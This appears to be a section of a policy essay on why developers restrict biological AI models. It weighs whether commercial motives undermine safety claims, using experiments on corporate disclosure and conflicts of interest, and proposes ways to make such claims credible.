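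Regulation explains at most part of the remaining gap. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them and report serious incidents, as Chan and colleagues note. For biological models, Manlangit and colleagues examined 14 US and four UK policies and found none with an enforceable duty that applies when a model produces a protein design, before anyone orders or makes the material. They did this work at a hackathon and legal experts did not check it, so they may have missed something. But most of what language-model developers do to manage risk is voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, and only a few governments have begun to require any of it.

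Hazard explains why language models have safeguards better than it explains why biological tools have fewer. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new language models after their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the eight Red tools that are fully open can't have identity checks or a reliable query screen. If hazard alone determined safeguards, those tools would be among the first to have such controls.

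Resources probably matter more. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that a handful of technology companies make the leading language models, while many research groups in different countries make biological tools. A few large companies can hire biosecurity staff and watch what their rivals do. The largest training runs for biology models are about a hundredth the size of those for frontier language models, and safety budgets are likely to be smaller too.

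Commercial interests also make it easier to add safeguards to language models. Most leading developers sell access to models that run on their own computers, so they already have the accounts and servers that a filter needs. Of the frontier language models with safeguards, 95% use a filter. Developers can also train language models to refuse requests, which doesn't work for protein models. But a biotech company with a hosted service could screen users' queries, as Biohub does.

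Language-model developers show that a company can profit from keeping its weights private and still document what it does about biological misuse. A well-funded biotech company that sells hosted access has less excuse than a university laboratory for documenting nothing. Its silence is also somewhat better evidence than the laboratory's that safety wasn't the main reason for restricting the model, though it faces far fewer public questions about biological weapons than chatbot developers do.

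## How mixed motives affect belief in safety claims

People may doubt a biotech company's safety reasons for restricting a model if they can see that it also makes money from the restriction. Psychologists and business researchers have tested how people react to mixed motives in experiments involving tobacco firms, oil companies and jars of coins. None of the experiments described here involved a biotech AI company, and many of the participants were students, so the results only suggest how scientists or regulators might respond.

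### Admitting self-interest

In 2003 Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested whether a company should admit that it benefits from its good works. *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003) describes how 160 students read about unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, sports clothing or health insurance. In one scenario, a software company offered to pay employees who volunteered as computer tutors. Some students read only that the company hoped to relieve a social problem, while others read that it also hoped to sell more software. The students then rated the company on qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity.

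When the benefit to the company was obvious, students rated the company lower if it claimed only to be helping society. Admitting the benefit did not appear to hurt it. Grier said in *The Perception of Deception*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that apparent deception made people sceptical, not the campaign itself. But among students who hadn't noticed the self-interest, companies that admitted it did worse than those that kept quiet.

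Most people who follow biotech AI could guess that EvolutionaryScale wanted to sell access to its largest models. If these results apply, the company would have lost little by saying so. A company has more to lose from disclosing a commercial motive when its audience knows less about its business.

A similar finding did not replicate. In 2015 de Vries and colleagues reported that people suspected an oil company of greenwashing (exaggerating its concern for the environment) more when it gave an environmental reason for an investment than when it gave profit as the reason. Their three experiments had only 157 participants in total. *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited* (Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad, 2024) reports a repeat of one of these experiments, as part of a study with 516 participants. The original difference was 0.98 standard deviations,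 and the new estimate was −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.38 to 0.21). Participants also had a better opinion of companies that gave an environmental reason, or both reasons, than of those that mentioned only profit.

This doesn't refute Forehand and Grier, who ran a different experiment, but both studies are based on the idea that people punish a company for hiding an obvious interest. Social science findings often fail to replicate. Zwaan, Nosek and Errington worked on a project that tried to replicate 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded for 151 (55%).

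### Suspicion of good deeds

*The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) describes two experiments on how people judge a distrusted company that supports a good cause. In the first, 128 students read about a fictional cigarette maker that gave money either to cancer charities, a cause closely related to its product, or to environmental ones. They learned of the gifts from either the company's own advertising or an independent organisation. The second experiment, with 124 students, used the oil company Exxon, for which the environment was the closely related cause. Students rated the companies from 1 to 7, and a control group was told nothing about any gifts.

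| What students learned | Cigarette maker | Exxon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any gifts | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Closely related cause, from the company | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Closely related cause, from an independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, from the company | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, from an independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

Each company got lower ratings when it advertised its support for a closely related cause than when it said nothing. Its ratings clearly improved only when the cause was unrelated and someone else reported the support.

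In every version, the students thought the company wanted to improve its image, rating this motive at about 6.5 out of 7. Their opinion of the company depended on whether they thought it also cared about the cause. They found the information about equally believable whichever source it came from, so they apparently accepted that the company had given the money and doubted only its reasons. People may find it harder to accept a claim that a protein model is dangerous while doubting the company's motives, because the claim is a judgement rather than a record of a payment.

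In a third experiment, 139 students learned that a company had either given $18.3 million to cancer organisations and spent $2.1 million advertising the gifts, or given $2.1 million and spent $18.3 million on advertising. The cigarette maker's rating rose from 3.27 to 4.17 when the gifts were larger and fell to 1.63 when the advertising was larger. The rating of a nicotine patch maker, which already had a good reputation, rose from 5.65 to 6.30 when the gifts were larger and fell to 4.21 when the advertising was larger.

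The patch maker is the closer comparison for a biotech company because it was respected and supported a cause related to its business. The result suggests that heavy publicity for a small safety programme could do more harm than silence. However, the study used extreme figures, and outsiders rarely know how much a company spends on safety or on promoting it.

### Warning people about a conflict of interest

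*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people may not discount advice enough when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, and that the disclosure can make the advice itself worse. People may likewise make too little allowance when a company admits that it profits from a restriction.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes how the researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and guessed its value. Advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a figure. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one version, the estimator saw a note under the advice disclosing that the adviser would profit from a high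 guess.

| Average result | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own best guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between the estimator's guess and the advice | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
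| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about their interest. Cain suggests that they may have felt less guilty because the estimator had received a warning, and that they may have inflated their advice to offset the distrust they expected. The advice rose by $4.00, but the gap between the estimators' guesses and the advice grew by only about $2.50. The estimators' errors increased and they earned less, though the difference in earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

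Most people undervalued the coin jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 261 people estimated house prices or gave advice on them. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 when the estimator didn't know this and $255,394 when the estimator did.

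Cain, Loewenstein and Moore developed this work in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sunita Sah repeated the main study in 2019, and FORRT's catalogue of replications records her attempt as successful under the same title. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed the estimators' guesses. The effect on advisers is therefore better supported than the effect on the people they advise.

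Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, for example when people learn how accurate past advice was or can punish a bad adviser. Cain and Banker reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious who was lying. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the reply seems right for biological risk, because if nobody misuses a withheld model, outsiders can't tell whether the restriction prevented an attack or the model was never dangerous.

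In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy describe another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that competition for clients may make it unnecessary.

People can also give too much weight to a source they know is biased. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the size of the US population, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A dramatic claim about a model's dangers might similarly influence readers even when they know that the company profits from making it.

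### The argument from self-interest

Critics who dismiss a company's safety claim because the company profits from it are relying on an argument with four steps:

1. The company earns money from the restriction.
2. A company in that position would cite safety whether or not the model was dangerous.
3. Its claim is therefore no evidence of danger.
4. The model is therefore not dangerous, and the restriction is only business.

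Biotech AI companies usually have a commercial reason to restrict release, but they don't always claim to be doing it for safety. Isomorphic Labs, Generate Biomedicines and Profluent all had good commercial reasons to keep their best models private, yet none of them cited safety when they described those models to customers or investors.

If the second step were exactly true, the third would follow, but the fourth still would not. A company can profit from a safety warning that is true, just as a locksmith can profit from warning people about real burglars.

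Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that publishing a certain model would add serious danger. The company would claim so 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were not. After hearing the claim, the reader should give a probability of

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 ÷ 0.44 = 18%

If the company would warn of danger 80% of the time whether or not the model was dangerous, its warning leaves the probability of danger at 10%. The probability would fall below 10% only if the company were more likely to give the warning when the model was safe. These figures are invented, but they show that a self-interested warning may not be evidence either way. The reader can then turn to evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, such as other researchers' retraining of Evo 2 on viral data.

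Even an honest speaker can be unreliable. Cain and Banker argue that conflicts of interest mostly bias people who mean well. They say that many people who recommended Enron shares before the company collapsed plausibly believed their own advice. A safety team could likewise sincerely overrate a danger because its employer profits from restriction, or underrate one because its employer wants to launch a product.

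A company's safety finding deserves more weight when it costs the company sales. A company that sells hosted access benefits if people believe both that its model is too dangerous to publish and that it is safe enough to sell. Both claims can be true, since hosting gives the company some control over how the model is used.

### Interests on both sides

People who play down biological risk can also have a financial interest. Air Street Press belongs to an investment firm that has backed Profluent, and it sees no reason to slow down AI research in biology. It cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995 after failing to make biological weapons under a trained biologist. The cult struggled to keep oxygen away from the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin, and its only anthrax was a vaccine strain.

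Readers can judge that argument without considering Air Street's investments. They can check the history and ask whether a protein model would have solved the problems that stopped the cult. Air Street accepts that AI might in theory help someone engineer a more dangerous strain, and that governments with weapons programmes would face fewer obstacles. It also says it wants to meet people building biodefence companies, so it could profit from some concern about biological weapons.

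Mohammed AlQuraishi, who complained in February 2026 that outsiders knew nothing of how IsoDDE worked, is developing open-source versions of AlphaFold, according to Scientific American. Gabriele Corso, who expected others to surpass IsoDDE, leads the company behind a competing open model. Their interest in open models doesn't make them wrong about IsoDDE. Neither was rejecting a safety claim, since in the article Isomorphic gave no safety reason for its secrecy.

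Biosecurity researchers who favour oversight want checks that don't depend on trusting developers. In *AI and biosecurity*, Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu, Tom Inglesby and their co-authors propose that a US federal agency evaluate a narrow class of biological models before release and restrict them where necessary. Officials would set the danger thresholds in advance and start from a presumption of openness. The researchers expected that the models of 2024 would not pose substantial risk by these measures. Three of them had helped to create Evo, so the proposed rules might one day apply to their own work.

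More recent proposals differ on access controls. Carter and Butchello favour vetting the users of riskier tools, while EBRC considers managed access premature. Experts can settle that disagreement by studying the tools and the drawbacks of restricting them, without determining any company's motives.

### What disbelief could cost

A company that repeatedly gives safety as the reason for commercial restrictions may not be believed when it discovers a real danger. Suppose it cites safety when restricting three harmless models, then finds that a fourth can redesign a toxin to escape detection. Developers of similar models might assume the warning is more marketing and publish theirs without checking for the same ability.

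Competitors could also use one company's commercial motive as an excuse to skip their own assessments. This reasoning would be mistaken, because that company's motive for withholding its model has no bearing on how dangerous a competitor's model is. The excuse might still persuade customers and journalists, especially if the first company had never published evidence that others could check.

Governments could make the opposite error and believe safety claims too readily. If officials accepted that every powerful protein model should be offered only through a hosted service to vetted users, they might require this by law. Established companies already run such services and could absorb the cost, while a university or a new competitor might have to stop releasing models. The law would then protect the established companies' sales even if the models were harmless.

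Bloomfield and his co-authors try to limit this problem by keeping the rules narrow. They suggest starting with models that either used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations to train on very large amounts of biological data or were trained on especially sensitive data that are not widely available. The largest ESM3 model used about a hundredth of that number of operations. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Companies could still lobby over which data count as sensitive, and a small developer working with such data would face the same review as a large one.

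### When profit helps a safety measure last

A commercial motive can also make a restriction more dependable. A measure that only costs money is easy to cut when sales fall or new managers arrive. If it brings in revenue, the sales staff have a reason to defend it. A company that sells hosted access can add safety checks cheaply because it already has accounts and logs.

A company's commercial motive for restricting a model protects the public only while the restriction is profitable. When ESMC 6B passed to a charity, its new owner no longer needed to sell access. If the model had been dangerous and the new owner careless, the commercial motive would no longer have protected anyone. The profit motive also supports only some safety measures, since it gives a company a reason to keep its weights private but not to turn away a paying customer with a worrying project.

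People may think less of measures that also make a company money. Løhre and colleagues describe experiments by Makov and Newman in which people rated a company's environmental projects lower when they also raised its profits than when they brought it no benefit. If people judge biosecurity the same way, they will prefer measures that only cost the company money, which are the ones a company in financial trouble is most likely to abandon.

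### Making a safety claim more credible

A company can give outsiders better reasons to believe its safety claims. The table lists five ways to do this, along with the tests of motive they would help the company pass.

| Remedy | Test | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Give a separate reason for each restriction | Coverage | Losing safety as a defence of commercial terms |
| Apply the same safety checks to paying users | Payment and cost | Staff time, slower sales and lost customers |
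| Let outsiders review confidential risk assessments | Record | Fees, delays and possible leaks |
| Give independent researchers access | Coverage | Computing, support and unwelcome findings |
| Put an expiry date on each safety reason | Change | Repeated assessments |

The easiest way for a company to make mixed motives clear is to give a separate reason for each restriction. EvolutionaryScale could have said that it barred commercial use of the 600-million-parameter ESMC to protect its sales, and removed viral data from the small ESM3 to reduce misuse. Readers could then have judged each measure separately. The coin-jar results suggest that being open about money isn't enough, since people who have disclosed a financial interest may feel freer to exaggerate. A company that admits its commercial reasons should therefore also let others check its safety reasons.

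A company is less likely to apply the same checks to paying users just for show, because doing so can lose it sales. Suppose it spends three hours checking each of 200 business customers, at $100 an hour, for a total of $60,000. If one customer worth $500,000 a year leaves rather than explain its project, the company loses more than eight times that amount in annual sales. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how lost sales could matter far more than staff costs.

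Outside reviewers of a confidential assessment would charge fees and might delay a launch, and lawyers could demand their report after an accident. The reviewers' income could also bias them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose profits overstated by hundreds of millions of dollars. Cain notes that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, which gave them a reason to keep clients happy. A government agency or a shared industry fund should therefore choose and pay the reviewers.

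Independent researchers could check a company's hazard claim, whatever its motive, by testing whether the restricted model is more dangerous than those people can already download. The company would have to provide computing time and technical help. Its contract should let the researchers publish their conclusion, even if they find no extra danger, while withholding sequences or methods that could help an attacker. The contract should also explicitly permit them to look for weaknesses in the safeguards, which Biohub's current policy might appear to forbid.

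To keep an old safety reason from justifying a restriction indefinitely, the company could promise that the reason would lapse after 12 months unless it published a new assessment. The restriction itself should not end automatically, because a missed deadline could then irreversibly release a dangerous model. The company could keep the model private after the reason lapsed, but it would have to describe this as a commercial decision. EvolutionaryScale announced the largest ESMC model in December 2024. Under this rule, the model's owner would have had to renew or drop any safety reason by December 2025, five months before Biohub published the weights.
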